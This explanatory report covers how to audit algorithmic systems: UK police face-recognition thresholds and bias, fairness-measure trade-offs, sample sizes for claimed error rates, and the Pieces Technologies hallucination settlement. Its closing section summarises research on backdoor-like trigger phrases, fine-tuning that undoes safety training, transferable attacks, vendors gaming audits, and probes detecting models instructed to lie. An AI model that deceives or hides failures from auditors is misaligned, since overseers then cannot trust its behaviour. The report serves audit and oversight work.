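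These figures count possible matches whether they are right or wrong, so they don't show that the system lost three quarters of its value. Out of 1,000 searches, 420 fewer produced a possible match. If 400 of those would have turned up only strangers who resembled the suspect, the higher threshold spared many innocent people from suspicion and officers from wasted work. If 200 would have included the right person, the police lost 200 chances to identify a suspect. The case for the reversal depends on which is closer to the truth.

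A count of leads is a bad way to choose a threshold, because a lower threshold always produces more of them. With no threshold, every search would yield a lead. The police could instead have counted how many of the correct photographs scored above the higher threshold in past searches that ended in a confirmed identification. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7% of the correct matches. The loss is probably larger on poor images, so the forces may have had a legitimate complaint, but the drop from 56% to 14% doesn't establish that.

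The police lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm", in a statement quoted by DESIblitz. That aim is legitimate, but someone has to weigh it against the harm of false matches. The police did so privately, and the Home Office and the police chiefs later refused to disclose the threshold in use.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that the software finds over 99% of true matches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, correct matches reach 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the false-positive rate for Black women is at least 9.9%. This suggests that the police use a threshold in that range. If so, the "limited set of circumstances" in which the Home Office says the problem arises includes the police's everyday setting.

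### Human review and what has happened since

The Home Office's main defence is that people check every result. A trained operator compares the pictures by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence. The police treat the result as intelligence, not as evidence, and the algorithm makes no decisions. The Home Office also says these safeguards were in place before the test, and that the police have since reissued the training and guidance.

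Review can greatly reduce the harm without making it more equal. Suppose reviewers catch nine out of ten false matches, whatever the person's race. At a threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate would fall from 9.9% to about 1% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.01% for White women. Far fewer people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between the two rates would stay at about 100. It would shrink only if reviewers caught a larger share of the false matches for Black women. They may well catch a smaller share, since a false match with a high score tends to be a close lookalike.

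The laboratory left human review out of its test, so it didn't measure how well that safeguard works. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. But an officer can question an innocent person, or search their home, without arresting them, and nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a false match.

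The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter, and the inspectors published their findings in November 2026. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, the inspectors found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without enough other checks, and that forces did not always record their searches. Errors are hard to trace without a record, because nobody can later establish why a person became a suspect.

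The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the threshold was briefly raised. The two counts may cover different searches, but the 74% rate does not suggest that the stricter setting was restored.

Other public bodies had trouble getting information about the system. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, first heard of the bias about a week before it responded with its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It was disappointed because it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Two of the elected commissioners who oversee local forces concluded in a statement for their national association, the APCC, that the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards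 in place". On 4 November 2026, the government promised new legislation and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

The Home Office had commissioned a good independent test, which revealed the problem. The test alone did not protect anyone, because the people who saw the results first could also set the threshold and keep it secret.

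### Idemia, and why thresholds don't carry over

The Home Office has also bought new Idemia software for a national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same 401 people and much the same reference set. This time the highest score for the wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981, so any threshold between them gave 100% correct matches and no false positives in any group.

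Outside that range, differences between groups returned. At a threshold of 7,727, the correct-match rate fell to 97.4% for Asian subjects, 95.2% for White subjects and 92.5% for Black subjects. At 2,010, the false-positive rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41.

The Home Office's written summary reflected this accurately, describing the new algorithm as one that police can use "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Wilding and Boffey quote a spokesperson's shorter version, that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". This version leaves out that the claim is true only at those settings.

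Even the careful version may not hold in daily use. The laboratory found the error-free range from the same searches it scored, and it searched clear photographs against only 180,000 pictures. A database of many millions would contain closer lookalikes, which would raise the highest wrong score, and blurred pictures would reduce the lowest right score, so the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 could easily close. The Home Office says the results will inform the new service's settings and operator training, but the police will still need to test those settings on the kind of pictures they submit.

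A buyer can't compare the two products by their thresholds. Cognitec's 0.90 and Idemia's 3,500 are on different scales, and even two products that both score from 0 to 1 may spread their scores differently. A vendor could square every score, so that 0.90 became 0.81, and square the threshold too, without changing any decision. A score of 0.90 also doesn't mean that a match has a 90% chance of being right, because that chance depends on who is in the database and how often the person in the picture is among them.

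A buyer can compare vendors' software by fixing one error rate and comparing the other. With no false positives in the test, Cognitec's software found 91.9% of the true matches and Idemia's found all of them. With a small number of false positives, the buyer can also compare the differences between groups.

| Product and threshold | Correct matches | False positives, everyone | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
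| Cognitec at 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% |
| Idemia at 2,212 | 100% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

On this evidence, Idemia's software is better than the old software at both finding people and treating groups alike. No change of threshold could have made the old software match it. Within a single product, changing the threshold to reduce missed cases increases false alarms, but a better product can reduce both. A vendor that says a high false-positive rate is unavoidable if offenders are to be caught may therefore be selling a less accurate product.

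The same caution applies to new versions. If an update shifts the scores and the buyer keeps the old threshold, the error rates will change.

### Database size and the Corsight test

Each photograph in a database is another chance for a stranger to look like the person in the picture. If one comparison produces a false match with a small probability $p$, and the errors are independent, a search through $N$ photographs produces at least one with probability

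$$1 - (1 - p)^N \approx N p$$

The approximation holds while the result is small, and it means a database ten times as large produces about ten times as many false positives. The chance of finding the right person hardly changes. A vendor can therefore report a lower false-positive rate by testing on a small database or by quoting the rate per comparison. For example, Cognitec's rate of 0.2% of searches at a threshold of 0.85 is equivalent to roughly one false match in 90 million comparisons.

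The police database has about 105 times as many photographs as the laboratory's reference set. By this formula, a false-positive rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in a search of the full database. This crude estimate is probably too high, because some faces resemble many others, so errors cluster in fewer searches. Still, it shows why finding no false positives at 0.90 in the test doesn't guarantee that there will be none in practice.

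Database size can determine whether a product counts as fair. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that scans passers-by and alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. The laboratory ran the software on video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff, in which 401 volunteers walked past the cameras among the crowd. It used a watchlist of 180,000 photographs and scaled the results to smaller, more realistic watchlist sizes.

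The laboratory called the software "equitable" if any statistically significant difference between groups was too small to matter to the people affected. It relied mainly on police guidance that false alerts should usually stay below 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). Black women had the highest false-positive rate, so the verdict at lower thresholds depended on their rate.

| Threshold | Measured, 180,000 photographs | Estimated, 18,000 photographs | Estimated, 1,800 photographs |
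|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.67% | 0.267%, not equitable | 0.027%, equitable |
| 45 | 5.02% | 0.502%, not equitable | 0.051%, equitable |
| 40 | 10.24% | 1.024%, not equitable | 0.103%, not equitable |

At a threshold of 50, the software fails the laboratory's fairness test with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs and passes with one of 1,800. The shorter watchlist reduces everyone's false alerts by the same factor, so Black women are still far more likely than White women to trigger one. The test is whether the worst-off group has few enough errors. That is a reasonable requirement, but a buyer who reads only the word "equitable" might expect equal error rates.

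At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software found 89% of the people on the watchlist, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, about one passer-by in 5,700 would set off a false alert. On one of the test days, an estimated 35,000 people passed the cameras on Oxford Street, so officers could expect about six false alerts. If five people on the watchlist also walked by, the software would find four or five of them, and more than half of the alerts would be wrong. A watchlist of 1,800 photographs would produce a false alert only about every other day, but it would include fewer wanted people.

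A false alert in the street affects someone at once. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, told reporters that officers detained him for 30 minutes after the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly matched him. He has brought a legal case against the force. Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

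The share of people the software found varied slightly more with conditions on the day than with demographic group. At a threshold of 55, it ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus, compared with 86% for White men and 94% for Black men. Cognitec's software, by contrast, had found Black men least often at its strictest setting, so a buyer can't assume that different products share the same weaknesses.

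### Why fairness measures conflict

Better software reduces both kinds of error, but as long as some errors remain, there is a mathematical limit to how equal their rates can be across groups. This result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. The vendor replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why both claims can be true of the same tool.

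The proof starts from the formula for precision, the share of flagged cases that the system was right to flag. With base rate $b$, multiplying out that formula gives

$$\text{precision} \times (1-b) \times \text{FPR} = (1-\text{precision}) \times b \times \text{TPR}$$

and dividing both sides gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{TPR}$$

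If two groups have the same precision and true-positive rate, the last two factors are equal for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the system never raises a false alarm or never catches anything.

Suppose a lender uses a tool to flag applicants who are likely to default. In group A, 400 of 1,000 applicants would default, and in group B 200 of 1,000 would.

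| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would default | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged, would repay | 100 | 50 |
| Not flagged, would default | 100 | 50 |
| Not flagged, would repay | 500 | 750 |
| True-positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 16.7% | 6.3% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of defaulters. But an applicant from group A who would repay is almost three times as likely to get a flag as one from group B. (The tool would also miss the four-fifths pass mark used in US hiring, because 60% of group A and 80% of group B get through.)

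If the lender makes any two of precision, false-positive rate and the share of defaulters caught equal across the groups, the third will differ. For example, it could change the thresholds to give both groups a false-positive rate of 10%. If the tool still caught 75% of defaulters in each group, its precision would be 83% in group A and 65% in group B, so a flag on someone from group B would be wrong about twice as often. If the lender instead kept precision at 75% and the false-positive rate at 6.3% for both groups, the tool could catch only 28% of the defaulters in group A.

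Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They asked for three things. Scores should be calibrated, meaning that of the people with a score of 0.3, 30% turn out to be true cases in every group. True cases should have the same average score $y$ in both groups, and everyone else should have the same average score $x$. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

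$$b\,y + (1-b)\,x = b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b\,(1 + x - y) = x$$

This has to hold for both groups with the same $x$ and $y$. If their base rates differ, that is possible only if $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so the tool must predict perfectly, scoring every true case 1 and everyone else 0. The conflict remains even if the vendor supplies only scores and lets the buyer set the threshold.

Vendors cannot justify every difference between groups by citing these results, because the formula also shows how large a difference the base rates can account for. Suppose the person in the picture is in the police database for 20% of searches with White faces and 30% of searches with Black faces (invented figures). If the software finds the same share of true matches in both groups, equal precision requires a false-positive rate about 1.7 times as high for Black subjects. In the test of Cognitec's software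 at a threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate was more than 100 times as high for Black subjects. No plausible difference in base rates explains that gap, and Idemia's results on the same people show that better software could avoid most of it.

When two groups have similar base rates, the conflict between equal precision and equal false-positive rates is small. With base rates of 10% and 11%, one group's false-positive rate needs to be only about a tenth higher than the other's. Measured base rates can also be wrong. A lender learns who defaults only among the people it lends to, and arrest records show whom the police arrested, not who committed crimes. A tool can look equally precise for two groups just because the records are biased in the same way as its predictions.

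A claim that a system is "fair" or "unbiased" is incomplete until the vendor says which measure it used. An applicant who would repay a loan cares most about the false-positive rate, while a loan officer deciding how far to trust a flag needs the precision. When an employer uses a tool to pick out good candidates, the good candidates it might overlook care most about the true-positive rate. If a vendor claims that all three measures are equal across groups with clearly different base rates, and its product makes mistakes, at least one of the figures is wrong or comes from a different threshold.

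## How many tests it takes to check a claimed rate

Every error rate that a vendor or laboratory reports is an estimate from a limited number of cases, so chance affects it. If a product fails once in 1,000 uses, a test of 100 cases will find no failures about nine times in ten, and the vendor can honestly report a failure rate of zero. A buyer therefore needs to know how many cases the tester checked and which other rates are consistent with the result.

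### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails on each case with probability $p$, independently of the other cases. The chance that it gets through $n$ cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

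$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were above 1%, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

| Claimed failure rate | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30 |
| Below 1% | 300 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Below 0.001% | 300,000 |

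Drug-safety specialists use this rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. It also works for subgroups such as women or older patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, because a count of zero may mean they missed them.

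The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if there is one failure and 6.3 if there are two. Claude Opus 4.7 made no mistakes on Anthropic's 600 election prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently made one. The upper bounds on their error rates are 0.5% and 0.8%, so the test can't show which model is better.

With more failures, a buyer usually wants a lower limit too. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of tests. The simplest version is

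$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate. For 20 failures in 1,000 cases, it runs from 1.1% to 2.9%. Because of the square root, halving the width takes four times as many cases.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for staff. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" hallucinations below one in 100,000, which is the same number. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General's office announced a settlement over these claims. Its press release described the company's metrics as "likely inaccurate" but didn't include an alternative rate.

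By the rule of three, supporting the claim takes about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors. If the checkers found one error, they would need to check about 470,000 in total. Pieces had enough summaries, with more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but checking them is slow. If a physician needs ten minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, 300,000 checks take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

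Pieces used software to reduce this work. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system picked summaries at random, a second AI flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviewed the flagged ones. This makes large samples practical, but the physician never sees an error that the second AI misses. If that AI catches 80% of severe errors, 300,000 summaries with no errors found provide only as much evidence as 240,000 checked without misses, and the company needs 375,000 to make up the difference.

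If physicians read 300 of the unflagged summaries and found no severe errors, the upper bound on their rate among unflagged summaries would still be 1%, a thousand times the advertised rate. Planting severe errors in a few hundred summaries and counting how many the second AI catches would be more efficient, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

The figure also depends on what counts as severe. The settlement describes a hallucination as an output that is "incorrect or misleading", as quoted in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces's advertised rates covered only the most severe hallucinations, under a risk classification the company built itself. A broader definition can give a much higher rate. Clinical Trials Arena covered a pilot study of other software in which 21 of 50 medical summaries by the older model GPT-4o contained some incorrect information.

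Refuting such a claim takes far fewer cases than supporting it. In a press release the year before the settlement, Pieces Technologies (2023) gave its severe hallucination rate as less than 0.1%, 100 times its later limit, and said that its error rate was "improving rapidly". If the true rate was still 0.1%, a hospital that checked 3,000 summaries would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error. If the true rate was 0.001%, the chance would have been only 3%. The chance that a test detects a problem of a given size is its statistical power, so this check has 95% power to detect a rate of 0.1%. Finding no severe errors, however, would not establish the advertised figure.

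Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In its statement, quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it objected that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products and that there is no industry-wide system for classifying such errors. Both points may be fair, but a hospital can't learn from them how many summaries a physician read. The company's spokesperson said it did give investigators its evidence and calculations.

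The settlement carried no financial penalty. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), for five years Pieces must either disclose the definition of any accuracy metric it advertises and the method behind it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. To support a claim, an auditor would need as many clean summaries as Pieces does.

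### Ten photographs of one person

At a threshold of 0.90, the National Physical Laboratory found no false positives in 3,914 searches with the UK police's face-recognition software. If the searches were independent, the upper bound on the false positive rate would be 0.08%, or about one in 1,300. But the photographs showed only 401 people, about ten searches each. Someone with no close lookalike in the database is unlikely to produce a false match with any of their ten photographs, so the last nine searches add little information. If all ten searches for a person always gave the same result, the test would have only 401 independent results, and the upper bound would be 0.75%.

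The right number lies somewhere between these extremes, and the laboratory's own results allow a rough estimate. At a threshold of 0.80, it reports a false-positive rate of 2.7% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For 3,914 independent searches it would have been about half as large:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.027 \times 0.973}{3914}} \approx 0.0026$$

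A standard error twice as large means about a quarter as much information, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent searches. The upper bound at 0.90 is about 0.3% if results cluster by person to the same degree there. For the 60 Black women in the test, the upper bound is higher, at about 0.5% if every search counts separately and 5% if each woman counts once.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, show how this problem can distort a comparison between products. They simulated two face-matching algorithms with the same true false-match rate and tested them on five images of each of 50 people. Three of the six methods they tried for calculating confidence intervals could have led a tester to conclude that one algorithm was worse. They recommend the Wilson interval:

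$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Here $n$ is the effective number of cases, after allowing for repeated images of the same people. When a test finds no errors, the simple interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is certain to be zero. The Wilson interval still gives an upper limit above zero.

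### When one group is small

Suppose a bank tests a fraud filter on honest customers, 1,000 from group A and 40 from group B. The filter wrongly flags 50 customers in group A, or 5%. Under the z-test used for hiring tools, the difference between the groups is statistically significant only if the filter flags at least 5 of the 40 in group B. The table gives the chance of each result if group B's true false-positive rate is 5%, the same as group A's, and if it is 10%, twice as high.

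| Flagged in group B | What the bank concludes | If the true rate is 5% | If the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Group B does no worse | 67.7% | 22.3% |
| 3–4 | Group B does worse, but not significantly | 27.5% | 40.6% |
| 5 or more | Significant disparity | 4.8% | 37.1% |

If the filter is twice as likely to flag honest customers in group B, the bank will miss the disparity in 63% of such tests. If the filter treats both groups alike, the bank will find a statistically significant disparity about one time in twenty, and group B's measured rate will then be at least 12.5%, two and a half times group A's. If the bank ignores significance and looks only at the ratio, false alarms become much more common. A filter that treats both groups alike would appear to flag group B at least one and a half times as often as group A in about a third of tests.

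Adding customers from group A hardly helps, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 40 people in group B. To detect the doubled rate 80% of the time, a common target for power, the bank needs about 250 people from group B. If it can't find that many, it should report the interval for the difference instead of saying it found no significant gap.

In the face-recognition test, the software found 90.1% of the true matches for Black women and 83.0% for Black men at the strictest threshold. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal, was 0.051. This is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the difference did not count as significant. But with only 60 women and 51 men, the result is consistent with a true gap of anywhere from almost zero to about 14 percentage points.

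Under one of the laboratory's criteria, a system counts as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant. A vendor could more easily meet that criterion by testing fewer people. The laboratory acknowledges that a smaller group of volunteers would have made real differences harder to detect. A buyer who adopts this criterion should therefore set a minimum number of people per group.

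### Many comparisons and many runs

If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 needs a p-value below 0.0025. The correction reduces power, so an auditor should choose the most important comparisons before seeing the data.

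The National Physical Laboratory wrote that corrections for multiple comparisons "were not needed" in its evaluation. It made twelve main comparisons by sex, ethnicity and age, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the cut-off for significance to about 0.004. The differences between ethnic groups and the higher false-positive rate for Black women than for Black men have p-values below 0.001, well under that cut-off. The overall difference in false positives between men and women has a p-value of 0.025 and would no longer be significant. The laboratory's most serious findings therefore hold up, but the overall difference between men and women warrants more caution.

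Repeated runs of a language model, like repeated photographs, may not count as independent tests. Suppose a tester sends each of 100 prompts to a chatbot ten times and finds 50 failures in 1,000 replies, or 5%. If every prompt has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt, the replies are 1,000 independent cases, and the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. But if five prompts fail every time and the other 95 never do, the repeats add no information, and the margin is about 4.3 points. Publishing the results for each prompt lets the buyer see which situation applies.

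Running the same prompt repeatedly helps find failures that happen only occasionally. A prompt that gets a harmful reply one time in ten will look safe in a single run 90% of the time, but 30 runs will produce at least one harmful reply 96% of the time. To estimate the overall failure rate, a tester with a fixed budget will usually learn more from new prompts than from repeats.

The rule of three also assumes that the tester would have published the result whatever it was. If a product fails 1% of the time and its vendor runs 20 tests of 300 fresh cases each, the chance that at least one test shows no failures is 63%. The buyer needs the combined result of every run, including any the vendor made while it was still adjusting the test. In this example, that would be about 60 failures in 6,000 cases.

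Picking the best run also distorts comparisons between vendors. Suppose one product answers 90% of questions correctly, and its vendor runs ten tests of 500 fresh questions each. The best of the ten will score about 92% on average. A rival that is right 91% of the time and publishes its only run will usually look worse, even though it is more accurate.

### Tests that can stop early

Auditors often want to look at results as they come in, so they can stop as soon as they find a problem. With an ordinary significance test, this is another form of multiple comparison, because each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Deciding on the sample size in advance avoids these extra false alarms, but an auditor may then keep testing long after the evidence is clear, while the system goes on treating people unfairly.

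Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a way to look after every case without raising the false-alarm rate. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the system treats two groups differently. In each round, the auditor takes one case from each group and updates the gambler's money $K$:

$$K_t = K_{t-1} \times \bigl(1 + \lambda_t (y_B - y_A)\bigr)$$

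In the fraud example, $y$ is 1 if the filter flags the customer and 0 if it doesn't. The stake $\lambda_t$ is set before the auditor sees the result and lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative stake is a bet that the filter flags group A more often. With a stake of 0.5, the gambler gains half her money if the filter flags only the customer from group B, loses half if it flags only the one from group A, and otherwise keeps what she has.

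If the filter flags both groups equally often, the game is fair, and the gambler's average wealth stays at $1. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check her wealth after every round, and stop and declare the system unfair if it reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, describes the general principle that large winnings in a game that would be fair under some hypothesis are evidence against that hypothesis.

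The number of pairs needed depends mainly on the size of the gap between the two groups' rates. If the filter flags 30% of honest customers in group B and 10% in group A, a gambler with a constant stake of 0.5 needs about 50 pairs on average. If the rates are 10% and 5%, she needs more than 300 pairs even with the best stake, which a real auditor would have to learn during the test. In general, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

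Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and health-insurance data, using models they knew to be unfair. They compared it with an ordinary test that the auditor repeats after each batch. The repeated test raised far too many false alarms unless it was corrected, and the corrected version was slower than the betting method. The betting method also kept its guarantee when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, as can happen when a vendor updates its product.

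The basic version tests for exactly equal rates, so with enough data it will detect differences too small to matter. The researchers provide a variant that ignores gaps below a size the auditor chooses. The gambler never reaching $20 does not prove that the system is fair. The auditor also has to choose the groups, but *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to audits in which testers pick the groups and cases as they go. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends it to several streams of data at once.

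A hospital could use the same kind of bet against an advertised error rate of 0.001%. If it bets that the true rate is 0.1%, it loses about a thousandth of its money on each clean summary and multiplies its money by 100 on each severe error. If the first severe error turns up within about 1,600 summaries, the hospital has at least $20 and can reject the claim. If the true rate is 0.1%, this will happen about 80% of the time.

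Stopping early can't help a vendor prove that the rate is below 0.001%. The vendor has to bet against the hypothesis that the rate is 0.001% or higher, and in a fair game each clean summary can add only about 0.001% to the vendor's money. Turning $1 into $20 takes about 300,000 clean summaries, the same number that the rule of three requires.

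## What auditors can verify at each level of access

What auditors can verify depends on how much of the system the vendor lets them access. A hospital that wants to check 3,000 summaries needs someone to provide them, and a clean result is of little use if the vendor changes the model the following week.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each word it wrote. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights (its trained parameters) and activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and can train it further. Outside-the-box access covers documents, data, code and internal test results about the system.

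These kinds of access aren't cumulative. An auditor might be able to read all of a vendor's test reports but not query the system, or might have the model's weights but not know what data it was trained on. The kind of access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked.

| Claim | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| "Blocks 95% of harmful messages" | Black-box access and labelled messages |
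| "Treats both dialects equally" | Black-box access and harmless messages in each dialect |
| "The model is safe even without our filters" | Access to the model with the filters off |
| "The model has no dangerous knowledge" | White-box access, to see whether a little training brings the knowledge out |
| "Our test questions weren't in the training data" | Outside-the-box access to the training data |
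| "We published every test we ran" | Outside-the-box access to test logs and staff |
| "Customers get the model we tested" | Production records, or technical proof of which model ran |

Buyers mostly encounter claims like the first two, for which auditors often find cases harder to get than access to the model. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, needed an agreement with pymetrics to obtain four million real job applications, because querying the company's models could not have produced them.

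### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can show that failures exist but not that they are absent. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for cases like the ones in the test. For example, a model might misbehave only when a message contains an odd phrase that appears in one message in a billion. A test of 300,000 random messages would have a 0.03% chance of including that phrase, but an attacker who knew it could trigger the failure every time.

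With white-box access, the auditor can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor uses the weights to calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards a failure, makes that change, and repeats the process. The auditor can also train the model on a few harmful examples. Researchers have found that this can undo most of a model's safety training, which suggests that the safety training had suppressed the harmful abilities without removing them. This matters a great deal to a buyer who plans to train the model on its own data.

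An auditor with only black-box access can't tell whether a chatbot's refusal of a harmful request came from the model or from a filter. A vendor that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve these problems, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

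The paper's example of testing whether a chatbot panders to users' politics is less convincing. Casper and colleagues point out that if nobody could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, this would be better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But a capable model has to keep track of what the user has said, so the information will almost always be there. Finding it doesn't show that the model panders, so the auditor would still need to read conversations.

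Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum auditors need because it works on any kind of model, provides evidence about the specific system under audit, and makes queries easy to repeat. They describe the results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", but this holds only if the auditor can test the same configuration that customers use, and the researchers who tested chatbots on voting questions mostly could not. Still, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient. Black-box auditors can also gain some of the benefits of white-box methods by developing attacks on open models and then trying them on closed ones. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were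 developed this way.

### Testing how much access helps

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what access to a model adds to an audit. For each of three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how deep the probe's access to the audited model went, how many queries the probe could use and how large the probe was, and ran every combination 64 times.

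In the fairness task, the researchers built 1,650 small classifiers. Each made a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers, one of which indicated which of two groups the case belonged to. The researchers deliberately made some classifiers much fairer than others. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's responses, and estimated the gap between the two groups' average predictions. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

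An auditor can measure a fairness gap from the model's outputs alone, because the gap is the difference between two groups' average outputs. Access to the model's internals doesn't increase the sample size. If the auditor simply counts decisions and both groups have approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 10 percentage points with 50 people per group and about 2 with 1,000.

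In the second task, the probe had to detect whether a developer had altered a classifier's response before passing it on. With only the yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the probe's size. The AUROC rose to about 0.69 on average when the probe also had access to the raw score and all the hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output. Using more than about 100 queries per classifier helped little.

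A vendor willing to alter answers might also alter the internal numbers, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder. If the product is on sale, an easier check is to send the same inputs through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. The comparison won't show what happens inside the model, but it can catch a vendor that gives auditors better answers than it gives customers.

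The lie-detection task used four open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each had answered whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. These are the average AUROCs:

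| | Without hidden layers | With one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Giving the probe access to one hidden layer improved its score more than giving it thirty times as much data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so an auditor who gets the layer nearest the output has little reason to ask for the rest. Results varied by model, though. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers.

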